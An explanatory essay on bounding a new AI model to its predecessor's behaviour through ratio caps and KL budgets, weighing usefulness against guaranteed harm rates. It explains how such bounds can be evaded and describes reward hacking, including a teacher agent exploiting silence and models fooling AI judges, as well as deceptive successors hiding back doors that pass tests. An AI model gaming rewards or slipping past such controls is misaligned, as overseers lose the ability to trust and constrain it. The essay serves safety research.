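# The usefulness cost of confining a new AI model to its predecessor's behaviour

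## What does it mean to confine a new model to its predecessor's behaviour?

Confinement to a predecessor is a proposed safety measure for a developer who has just trained an AI model more capable than earlier ones and cannot yet show that it is safe. The developer usually also has an older, smaller model with a long record of use. Under the proposal, the developer deploys the new model immediately but restricts it to what the older model might plausibly have done. The older model is the *predecessor*, the new model is the *successor*, and the successor under this restriction is the *confined system*.

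The meaning of that description depends mostly on the word "plausibly". To make the proposal precise, a developer has to replace the word with a number. This is fairly easy with language models because they already work with probabilities.

### Comparing two models reply by reply

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026, *Anchored Decoding*). For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01. A model's *output distribution* for a prompt is the set of all possible replies, with the probability of each.

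Anyone who can run both models can compute how likely each was to give a particular reply. If the successor gives a reply one time in two and the predecessor gives it one time in ten thousand, for example, the ratio is 5,000. Computing this ratio requires no opinion on whether the reply is true, useful or dangerous. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) base a method on this in *Conformal Policy Control*. They observe that nobody knows beforehand how the world will respond to an action, but the developer knows exactly how likely each candidate model is to take it.

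One reason to trust the predecessor is its record. After a few hundred million conversations, users have run into most of the ways in which a model commonly fails, and the developer has a fair idea of how often the bad failures happen. Another reason, and perhaps the better one for the worst harms, is lack of ability. A model too weak to plan a sophisticated cyberattack will not produce a working plan except by a fluke. Neither reason requires the predecessor to be good in general. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) likewise trust the humans whose behaviour serves as their standard only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. A predecessor that botches arithmetic and invents citations can still serve as the standard if its *harm rate* ε, the chance that one attempt by the predecessor causes a given serious harm, is tiny.

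### Three bounds

Write P(y) for the probability that the predecessor gives reply y, and C(y) for the probability that the confined system gives it.

The crudest rule is a *support cut-off*. The developer picks a threshold t, and the confined system never gives a reply y with P(y) below t. The successor chooses freely among the remaining replies.

A *ratio cap* keeps rare replies available but limits how much more common they can become. With a cap of k, C(y) ≤ k × P(y) for every reply y, where C(y) and P(y) are the probabilities that the confined model and its predecessor give that reply.

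A *KL budget* limits the average departure from the predecessor. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ C(y) × ln( C(y) / P(y) )

The sum runs over all replies that the confined system can give. For each one, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by how often the confined system gives that reply. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit, about 0.69 nats, for logarithms to base 2. Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence in terms of someone who sees a reply from the confined system and tries to tell which of the two models wrote it. The divergence is the amount of evidence for the right answer that this person can expect to get.

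A toy example shows how the three rules differ. Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, and the developer sets either t = 0.1, k = 10, or a KL budget of ln 10 (about 2.3 nats). The last three columns give the highest probability each bound allows for each reply.

| Reply | Predecessor | Successor, unconfined | Cut-off of 0.1 | Ratio cap of 10 | KL budget of ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
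| A | 89.9% | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% | 0% | 1% | 43% |

A cut-off at t also caps the ratio between the new model's probability for a reply, C(y), and the predecessor's, P(y). Every permitted reply has P(y) of at least t, and no probability exceeds 1, so C(y) / P(y) is at most 1/t. A cut-off at 0.1 therefore caps the ratio at 10. The cut-off is stricter than the ratio cap alone, because if the predecessor's total rate for some harm is below t, then each reply that causes the harm is also rarer than t, and the cut-off removes them all. But any particular long reply is rare. A reply of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. A workable cut-off therefore has to apply to single tokens or single actions, and the ratios then multiply from step to step.

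A ratio cap implies a KL budget. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of the ratios, so if no ratio exceeds k, the divergence can't exceed ln k. A cap of 10 limits it to about 2.3 nats, and a cap of 1,000 limits it to about 6.9.

A KL budget does not guarantee the matching ratio cap, as reply C shows. The budget that matches a ratio cap of 10 lets a one-in-a-thousand reply rise to 43%, because the budget constrains an average and the other replies can pull that average down. The gap is wider for rarer replies. If the predecessor gives a reply once in a billion times, and the confined system gives it 5% of the time but otherwise copies the predecessor, the ratio for that reply is fifty million. The KL divergence is only about 0.84 nats, which is also roughly the most that a ratio cap of 2.3 would allow.

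People still use KL budgets mostly because they are convenient. The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a program can allocate the budget token by token, as He and colleagues do. Their program can also save what it does not use on easy tokens for later ones. A KL budget does at least rule out outputs that were impossible for the predecessor, because the divergence is infinite if P(y) is zero and C(y) is not. More familiar measures of distance lack even that property. Cohen and colleagues find total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities, much worse. A limit of that kind can let a system do anything on a small share of occasions, including things the predecessor would never do.

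### The safety argument

Under a ratio cap of k, any harm that the predecessor causes at rate ε happens at a rate of at most kε.

The proof is a single sum. Collect all the replies that would cause the harm. Each is at most k times as likely under the confined system as under the predecessor, so the whole collection is at most k times as likely too. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove this for any event whatever. (Their k is a number of bits, so their multiplier is 2 to the power k.)

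Suppose the predecessor causes some disaster once in a billion attempts on average, and the developer sets k at 1,000. The confined system then causes it at most once in a million attempts on average. This limit holds even if the successor is trying to cause the disaster, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on the disaster.

The argument is unusual because the developer does not need to define or detect a harm, provided that the predecessor rarely causes it. The sum above works for any collection of replies, including one that nobody could write down. A filter that screens a model's replies, by contrast, has to recognise a dangerous reply, so somebody must already have thought of the danger.

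This holds only if a given text has the same effects whichever model wrote it. Also, ε is the rate for the specific prompt, which can be far above the average. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. Even a model that was never trained on the text will comply, so a bound relative to that model does not prevent the copying.

With a KL budget, Vyas and colleagues get a similar guarantee only by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average for nearly all of the system's replies. The chance that it strays is then added to the bound. If that chance is one in a thousand, the guarantee provides little assurance about one-in-a-million harms.

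### Where the idea came from

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Taylor was concerned about agents that pursue a badly specified goal too well. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

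A quantilizer is a ratio cap in another form. Keeping only the top tenth of a distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by ten, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the general rule that keeping the top fraction q multiplies probabilities by at most 1/q. The same limit applies to expected harm, which is at most 10 times the trusted distribution's for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher average score under the same cap. With a cap of 10, the highest average comes from giving the best-ranked action ten times its old probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens at the end of the top tenth. MIRI reports Taylor's reservations that everything depends on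 the choice of trusted distribution and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

A second line of work came from training language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a model by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for a reward, with the reward set by a second model that predicts human judgements. To stop the trained model from drifting too far from the original, the method subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between them. The practice spread widely, and ChatGPT is its best-known product.

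A penalty of this sort is much weaker than a KL budget because a large enough reward outweighs it. Cohen and colleagues found that the penalty no longer mattered once their system discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and when they raised it far enough to matter, the system learned nothing. They ended up building a hard budget into the model itself. Developers also don't know the exact divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that there are too many possible texts to compute it, so training programs estimate it from samples, and several common ways of using the estimates push the model in a direction that does not match the stated objective. The reference model is also usually the wrong one for present purposes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is most often the same model after an earlier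 stage of training, a version with no record of use.

The clearest statement of the guarantee comes from work on copyright. Vyas and colleagues call a model *near access-free* if, for each copyrighted work, its output distribution stays within a set number of bits of that of a model that never had access to the work. The second model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage, so the first is still unlikely to do so even if the bound allows it a much higher chance. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this criterion and still enable verbatim copying. Nevertheless, He and colleagues made the criterion practical for large models by keeping the outputs of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 close to those of a 1.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained only on openly licensed text.

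The proposal in its present form, with an older AI model as the reference and catastrophe as the harm, appeared in May 2024 on the forum LessWrong. In *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, J Bostock suggested running a potentially harmful model alongside a known-harmless one, such as GPT-4, and mixing their token probabilities so that the result stays within a KL budget. If the budget runs out, the harmless model continues alone. Bostock conceded that this limit on catastrophe was weak. One reader proposed instead letting the strong model choose only among the most likely 98% of the harmless model's actions. The reader reasoned that if the harmless model never has more than a 1% chance of taking an action that kills somebody, the strong model cannot take such an action at all. This does not quite work as stated, because if the harmless model has a hundred equally likely actions, each has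 a probability of 1% and 98 of them remain available, possibly including a lethal one. A fixed threshold on each action's probability solves this problem.

No developer is known to ship a general-purpose model under an enforced bound of any of these kinds relative to an earlier generation. The methods of He and colleagues and of Prinster and colleagues are research, though Prinster and colleagues explicitly allow for a safe reference model inherited from a previous deployment. Even the training penalty is becoming less common. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that those of Kimi K3 use no reference model.

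### The same factor limits help

The proof of the kε guarantee doesn't depend on the replies being harmful, so it also applies to successful replies. If the predecessor solves a task with probability p on one attempt, the confined system solves it with probability at most kp.

When k is 1,000 and the predecessor solves a problem once in ten million attempts, the confined system solves it at most once in ten thousand, even if the successor alone could solve it easily. If the predecessor solves a problem once in five hundred attempts, the cap allows near-certain success. The same cap limits a disaster that the predecessor causes once in a billion attempts to at most once in a million.

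Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal limits a new model's usefulness. They describe it as having "no roadmap to A+ performance", though they expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance". Others may doubt that it would allow even this. The dispute is over whether people want a new model for work that its predecessor could already do now and then, or for work that its predecessor would almost never have done.

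## How much new capability can a bound let through?

If the predecessor solves a task at rate p, a ratio cap of k limits the confined system's success rate to the smaller of 1 and kp. This ceiling doesn't depend on the successor's ability, so on every task it is the same for a successor slightly better than the predecessor as for one far better than any human.

In theory, a confined system can reach this ceiling. Suppose the predecessor solves a problem once in fifty attempts and the cap is 50. If the confined system gives only correct replies, in the same relative proportions as the predecessor, each becomes exactly fifty times as likely as before and the system always succeeds. With a cap of 10, it can make each correct reply ten times as likely and give fewer wrong ones, for a success rate of 20%.

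To reach the ceiling, the successor has to tell right replies from wrong ones. But even when it can work out the answer, the confined system can fall far short. Suppose the predecessor solves a mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts, nearly always by a long calculation, while the successor prefers a short argument that the predecessor would give once in a billion attempts. With a cap of 100, the confined system could solve the problem almost every time by the calculation, but at most once in ten million attempts by the short argument. A developer who only trims the successor's usual replies to fit the cap will therefore waste most of the improvement the cap allows, because the successor has to look for the best reply among those the predecessor might have written.

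Researchers studying how training changes language models have found a similar limit. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask whether later rounds of training give a model new abilities or only make it use old ones more reliably. They argue that training which keeps the model close to its starting version mostly makes it use old abilities more reliably. They call the behaviours that a model can produce with a realistic amount of effort its *accessible support*. The qualification about effort is necessary because a language model gives almost any text some probability, so hardly any behaviour is strictly impossible.

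Li and Liu distinguish behaviours that are rare, which show up if someone samples often enough, from behaviours behind a "barrier", which require a series of unlikely steps. Barriers are a serious problem for a ratio cap. Suppose a proof has twenty steps and the predecessor gets each one right half the time. It then completes the proof about once in a million attempts, and a cap of 1,000 on the whole reply limits the confined system to a success rate of about 0.1%. A cap of 2 on each step would allow a perfect proof every time, but it would also allow any harmful text of twenty steps to become about a million times as likely.

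### The price of success in nats

A KL budget has no fixed multiplier, so the useful quantity is how much divergence a given improvement costs. Raising the success rate on a task from p to q costs at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats.

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one with probability p, where heads means that a reply succeeded. Comparing the full replies can increase the divergence but can't reduce it, so the formula gives the minimum divergence between the two systems. The confined system diverges by exactly this minimum if it keeps the predecessor's proportions among the right replies and, separately, among the wrong ones.

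The same formula applies to harms, with the predecessor's harm rate ε in place of p. For each of four tasks, the table gives the smallest cap and the smallest KL budget that allow 90% success. It also shows the highest rate that each cap or budget would allow for a harm that the predecessor causes once in a billion attempts.

| Predecessor success rate (p) | Ratio cap needed | Harm allowed by that cap | KL budget needed | Harm allowed by that budget |
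|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 in a billion | 0.37 nats | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 in a billion | 1.76 nats | 10% |
| 0.001 | 900 | 0.9 in a million | 5.89 nats | 31% |
| One in a billion | 900 million | 90% | 18.3 nats | 90% |

Rare abilities seem to need few nats. The last task is a million times rarer than the one above it, yet it needs only about three times the budget. Unfortunately, rare harms need few nats for the same reason. Even the budget in the first row, which only raises a 50% success rate to 90%, lets a one-in-a-billion harm rise to 2.3%. For that budget to hold the harm to one in a million, the predecessor's own rate would have to be about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, which nobody could establish from a record of use.

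Bostock's 2024 post, *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, describes a related scaling problem. The probability of catastrophe grows in proportion to the allowed divergence, but the reward may grow more slowly, depending on how rewards are distributed. If the quality of the predecessor's replies follows a bell curve, a bound of B nats lets average quality rise by at most √(2B) standard deviations. Raising the bound from two nats to eight therefore doubles the maximum improvement, from two standard deviations to four. For a harm that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the predecessor, the same change nearly quadruples the maximum probability, from about 11% to 42%.

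Because of the square root, tightening the budget reduces the limit on harm faster than it reduces the possible improvement. Suppose the predecessor solves a task half the time. A budget that holds the one-in-a-billion harm to 1% allows about 77% success. A budget that holds it to one in ten thousand allows 52.3%, and one that holds it to one in a million allows 50.2%. Each hundredfold cut in harm reduces the improvement only about twelvefold or thirteenfold, but at one in a million almost no improvement is left. A ratio cap of 1,000 gives the same one-in-a-million limit and allows complete success on this task.

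If a few very rare replies carry enormous rewards, however, a small budget can raise the average reward a great deal. Cohen and colleagues would not welcome such a gain, because they think that in many settings a safety bound should, at the very least, keep an agent away from near-maximal reward. They expect a KL constraint to struggle to do so.

For the KL *penalty* used in training, Li and Liu derive the best response. It multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 0.1, this multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000. A success rate of one in a thousand rises to 96%, while a rate of one in a billion rises only to about one in 45,000. Doubling the reward would raise that second rate to 33%, so a developer who knows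 only β can't predict how large the ratios will get.

Bostock also ran a small experiment, which suggests that a confident predecessor can be a worse starting point than an untrained one. One network learned to predict the next item in an artificial sequence, and another learned by reinforcement learning to earn a score between 0 and 5. Bostock calculated the highest score possible at various distances from the first network. As the distance grew, this score levelled off well below what the second network achieved. With an untrained network as the reference, it approached the maximum. This was because the trained predictor confidently gave answers that were useless for earning the score and rarely gave good ones, while the untrained network had no such bias. At small distances the trained predictor was still the better reference, and Bostock was not sure why. This is a toy result, but it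 shows that a generally better predecessor need not have a higher p on every task.

### The window between useful and safe

Ratio caps look much more promising than KL budgets. Suppose a developer wants a success rate of at least q on some task and tolerates a harm at a rate of at most τ per use. Success at rate q requires kp ≥ q. The kε guarantee keeps the harm within the tolerated rate only if kε ≤ τ. The cap therefore has to satisfy

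q/p ≤ k ≤ τ/ε.

If q/p is larger than τ/ε, no cap does both jobs.

If the predecessor's harm rate is 10⁻⁹ and the tolerated rate is 10⁻⁶, the largest safe cap is 1,000. The new model can then reach a 90% success rate only on tasks that its predecessor solves with probability at least 0.0009, or about once in 1,100 attempts.

Rearranging the condition gives p/ε ≥ q/τ. In the example, the predecessor has to succeed at the task at least 900,000 times as often as it causes the harm. The new model can therefore become reliable at a task the predecessor rarely solves, provided the harm is rare enough by comparison. If the harm rate were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹, the developer could set the cap at a million and reach 90% on tasks that the predecessor solves about once in 1.1 million attempts.

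However, τ applies to each use, while a developer or regulator presumably cares about the chance that the disaster ever happens, which grows with the number of uses. If the total tolerated risk is 1% over the system's whole life, then 10,000 uses allow a risk of one in a million per use, and the cap can be 1,000 as before. Over a million uses, the cap has to fall to 10, and 90% success is possible only on tasks that the predecessor already solves at least 9% of the time. Over ten million uses, the cap is 1, and the confined system has to copy the predecessor exactly. With more uses than that, the predecessor alone exceeds the tolerated risk.

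Popular chatbots pass ten million uses very quickly, so this severely restricts offering a confined system to the general public. In effect, k is the factor by which the developer is willing to exceed the risk that the predecessor would have posed over the same number of uses. A developer willing to double that risk gets a cap of 2, which can raise a success rate of 45% to 90% but does very little for hard tasks. It would help to let the predecessor handle ordinary requests and save the confined system for a few thousand questions that are worth the extra risk.

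Each kind of harm also sets its own upper limit on k, and the strictest limit doesn't necessarily come from the worst harm. If the predecessor insults one user in a thousand and the developer will accept one in a hundred, k can't exceed 10, whatever the limit for catastrophic harm. In practice, the developer would probably catch insults with a filter and set k based on the harms the filter would miss.

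### Is a confined system any safer at equal power?

One objection is that all this effort adds no safety. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considered a quantilizer built from a language model trained on human writing. The operator prompts the model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task, samples many plans and keeps the best. With a single sample, the result is about as capable as a random good person. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the distribution it draws from.

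Taking more samples makes a quantilizer more capable by giving it access to less likely plans, but Jermyn argues that this also undermines the reasons to trust it. The best of many samples might come from the model imitating an extremely capable biologist, or the same biologist on the best day of their career. It might also come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

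A short calculation supports this. Suppose an operator reruns the predecessor until it solves the task, and every attempt has real effects. This takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected number of harms is ε/p. A confined system with a cap of 1/p can solve the task at the first attempt, and the guarantee limits its harm rate to the same figure, ε/p. In terms of what the developer can guarantee, confinement is therefore no safer than rerunning the predecessor until it succeeds.

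A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a system with no trusted distribution, not safer than the trusted model itself. They are meant for cases where the trusted distribution really is safe and the task does not need very hard filtering. The comparison with a system that has no trusted distribution is more relevant to a developer with a newly trained successor, because the alternative to confining the successor may well be to deploy it unconfined, with an unknown harm rate.

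The commenter's two conditions each widen the window for k. A safe distribution means a low ε, which raises the upper limit, and light filtering means a high p, which lowers the minimum. Jermyn's objection is decisive when useful and harmful outputs are about equally rare. If the predecessor solves the chemistry problem once in a billion attempts and causes a catastrophe equally often, a cap loose enough for 90% success guarantees only that the catastrophe rate will not exceed 90%. If it instead solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and causes the catastrophe once in a trillion, 90% success requires a cap of 90. As Jermyn says, that cap lets the catastrophe rate grow by the same factor as the success rate, but the catastrophe rate stays below one in ten billion.

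The limit on harm rises in proportion to power, but the actual rate of harm may be well below that limit. Suppose the predecessor writes a program that passes its tests once in a hundred attempts and a program with a hidden back door once in a million. The confined system returns only programs that pass, in the same proportions as the predecessor writes them. If programs with back doors never pass, the system never returns one. If they pass as often as other programs do, the rate stays at one in a million. The rate reaches one in ten thousand, the full hundredfold increase, only if every program with a back door passes. Jermyn's deceptive biologist is a reason to worry about this last case, since a deceptive author would take care to pass the tests. A developer who can't rule out deception by the successor has to plan for that case too.

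Another commenter pointed out that the usual guarantee for quantilizers, which concerns average cost, fails if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. This matters less for the window, which concerns how often a specified harm happens rather than its average cost. But the developer still has to choose τ for the worst event that the harm could include. "A serious accident", for example, covers events of very different sizes, and a rate that is tolerable for most of them may be intolerable for the largest.

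The hardest tasks for confinement are those where success usually brings harm with it. Jermyn's example is a biologist who invents an extremely beneficial technology that happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. If most successful replies to a request carry that side effect, ε for that request is close to p, and the ratio p/ε is far below the hundreds of thousands that the earlier example required. No choice of k helps, because any cap loose enough to allow the successful replies also allows the side effect most of them carry. Translating a contract is much easier. The predecessor might already do it well one time in three, so a cap of 3 would let the new model succeed every time, and a catastrophe from a bad translation is hard to imagine.

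## How tight must the bound be to guarantee safety?

How tight the bound must be depends first on its type, because a KL budget is much looser on rare harms than the matching ratio cap. If the predecessor causes a harm once in a billion attempts, a ratio cap of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) limits the new model to causing it in about 0.002% of attempts, while a KL budget of 10 nats allows up to 52%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that raising a reply's probability from a tiny q to a much larger but still small α adds about α × ln(α/q) nats of KL divergence. Because q appears only inside the logarithm, even an extremely rare reply can become much more likely without adding much divergence. One reader of Bostock's 2024 post complained that if the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing somebody, stabbing them adds only the logarithm of a trillion,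 about 28 nats.

A KL budget is effective against gibberish. Kwa and colleagues searched for the string of tokens that a reward model would score highest. The best one they found was gibberish, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But harmful text is usually fluent and can be written in many ways, so the predecessor's total chance of producing some version of it is far higher.

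Some researchers prefer the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms. A limit of 22,000 on this measure keeps the probability of the one-in-a-billion harm to about 0.5%. This is far below 52%, but still about two hundred times what the ratio cap allows. A developer who can enforce the cap has little reason to use either average instead.

### Keeping only the likeliest actions

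A rule that keeps only the predecessor's most likely 98% of actions can be too loose, as the earlier example of a hundred equally likely actions showed. It can also be too strict. If it removes a full 2% of the probability at each token, only about 13% of the predecessor's own 100-token replies would comply in full. The rule would then forbid most replies of that length from the trusted model, while still permitting some actions that model almost never takes.

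A fixed threshold for each token can still be too loose for long outputs. If the new model may use any token to which its predecessor gives a probability of at least 1%, it can make each of those tokens up to a hundred times as likely. The new model can still produce a harmful text if every token meets the threshold, however unlikely the predecessor was to write the whole text.

### Long outputs

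Ratio caps on single tokens multiply in the same way. A cap of 2 per token lets a 100-token reply become 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. No one could establish a harm rate low enough to make that safe. To keep the whole reply under a cap of 1,000, the developer would have to cap each token's ratio at about 1.07. For a 10,000-token output, the cap per token would have to be about 1.0007.

A single cap for the whole task is better. The program multiplies the ratios of all the tokens so far and allows the next token only what remains of the cap. If the cap is 1,000 and the first part of the reply has used a factor of 200, the rest can use a factor of 5. The successor can then depart from the predecessor where it matters most. Even so, a cap of 1,000 is only enough to settle about ten choices between two options that the predecessor gave equal probability.

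The running account of ratios has to cover everything the system does towards one goal, including its messages, its commands to other programs and its notes to itself. Otherwise the developer is in effect capping each step separately. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise developers to consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token. Bostock noticed that a system can see whether it has already taken an unlikely action by chance and can plan accordingly. This planning doesn't defeat the running account, because the cap holds for every complete reply.

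In a reply to the forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter expects a KL term to work mostly sentence by sentence. It would stop a model from writing nonsense but do little to restrain its long-term plans, so the model could write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. This intuition is untested, but the arithmetic supports it, because a sentence that follows naturally from the one before adds very little divergence, however bad the conclusion.

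Repeated quantilizing has the same problem. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of moves at each of 40 turns can make a particular line of play up to 10⁴⁰ times as likely. If it instead made a single choice of strategy for the whole game, the limit would be ten times. A participant in one forum exchange wanted to use this compounding deliberately. At each stage of a chess game, the AI would find a short plan leading to a position that the user rates as good but would need luck to reach alone. Repeating this would produce much better play than the user's, though not as good as an unrestricted engine's.

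Another participant objected that humans misjudge many of a strong engine's best moves, so a long series of approved steps could still lead to an outcome that the AI wanted and the user would have rejected. The first replied that each step aims only at the user's rating at the end of that stage, not at a distant goal. The objector accepted this but pointed out that the argument then relies heavily on the ratings. The reply also does little to reassure a developer who suspects the successor of deception, because a bound on each step does not control what the successor is aiming at.

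### When the predecessor is only an imitation

In the cases so far, the developer trusts the reference model itself. Cohen and colleagues study a case where the developer trusts certain people, and the reference is a model that has learned to imitate them.

Their first result is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Two distributions can both be close to a third and still be very far from each other, which is impossible with ordinary distances. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, while the imitator and the new system both take it once in a thousand times. The new system's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is about 0.001 nats. But the new system's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they would never do.

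Training an imitator reduces only the people's divergence from the imitator, not the reverse. The training penalty is large if the imitator misses something the people do, but tiny if it gives a small probability to something they never do. Ratio caps are easier to combine. If the new model's probability for any action is at most k times the imitator's, and the imitator's is at most j times the people's, then the new model's is at most kj times the people's. But ordinary training doesn't supply a value for j.

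The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns a weight to every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program could express, favours shorter programs, and updates the weights on the evidence. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an event that is simple to describe happens for the first time, some policy can then earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. The policy's total divergence from the imitator is at most about the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and one further number, plus a small constant.

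The proof gives every hypothesis a twin. If the original is "these people behave like cautious engineers", the twin is "these people behave like cautious engineers until the event happens, and then do whatever maximises the reward". If the twin's program is 30 bits longer, it starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, or about one part in a billion. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the evidence doesn't change their relative weights. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about one in a billion to maximising the reward from then on. A new system that does exactly this uses 30 bits of the bound, or about 21 nats, however long it continues.

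More training data barely helps. As people experience more, the simplest event that has never happened gets more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The new system can copy the imitator until an unprecedented event occurs, using none of the deviation the bound allows while it waits.

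This proof also matters for ratio caps. In the example, a cap of 2³⁰ would not restrict the reward-maximising policy at all, while a cap of 1,000 would limit its probability to about one in a million. If maximising the reward is harmful, the theorem in effect sets a minimum for ε in novel situations, however well the trusted people behave.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward depended on how positive a second program rated the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent had a strict budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

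With a bound of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more turns. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because once the transcript showed two people sitting in silence, Mixtral gave more silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy less consistently.

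GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat one in 82.3%. Doubling the conversation length while keeping the same total budget halved the divergence allowed per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

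A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to an unhappy student. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral while moving further than that from the people Mixtral imitates. The experiment had only seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. Silence is also rude rather than catastrophic, and the experiment did not test whether the strategies with the highest rewards are generally simple. But it does show that a small budget is enough for a system to settle into a simple behaviour that its reference model would rarely start.

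A developer who trusts the predecessor because of its own record avoids the triangle problem, because the predecessor is the trusted model. The problem returns if the developer really trusts the predecessor because it imitates decent people, or if its record covers only familiar situations. Hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations reveal little about what the predecessor would do in the first hour of a new kind of emergency. Its lack of ability still protects against harms that need a sophisticated plan, but not against simple ones, such as deleting every file on a server with a command only a few tokens long.

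### KL penalties and reward hacking

Developers have much more experience with KL penalties than with hard bounds. They have used these penalties, with mixed results, mainly against *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge model, then had a much larger model grade the results. They tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every run ended in similar reward hacking.

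*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on school mathematics problems, also with an AI judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the test problems before this training. Without a KL penalty, it learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. Accuracy was higher still, at 67.8%, with a method that steers training away from solutions where a small change to the model would sharply change its score.

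The penalty helped a model a third of that size less, raising its accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2%. When a fixed rule checked the smaller model's answers, leaving less to exploit, the penalty reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. A KL penalty can therefore improve accuracy when the reward is badly flawed and reduce it otherwise.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) explain in *Wrong the Same Way* why even perfect training with a penalty would not remove the flaw. If a checker gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest, the best penalised policy multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a question by the same factor. If 13% of the accepted answers were wrong before training, 13% are still wrong afterwards, whatever the weight of the penalty. In real training, the share can fall or rise. In their experiments with a tiny model that learned multiplication, it fell to 2.5%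 when each wrong answer got past the checker on only one question. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every question, a somewhat higher learning rate raised the share by about 60 percentage points.

KL divergence also doesn't measure how bad a reply is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a few rare replies get enormous scores by mistake, a system can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the model it started from. Their tests of two reward models suggested that current errors are not distributed this way. If the errors are also independent of a reply's real quality, a weaker KL penalty can make the system much more useful, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are independent.

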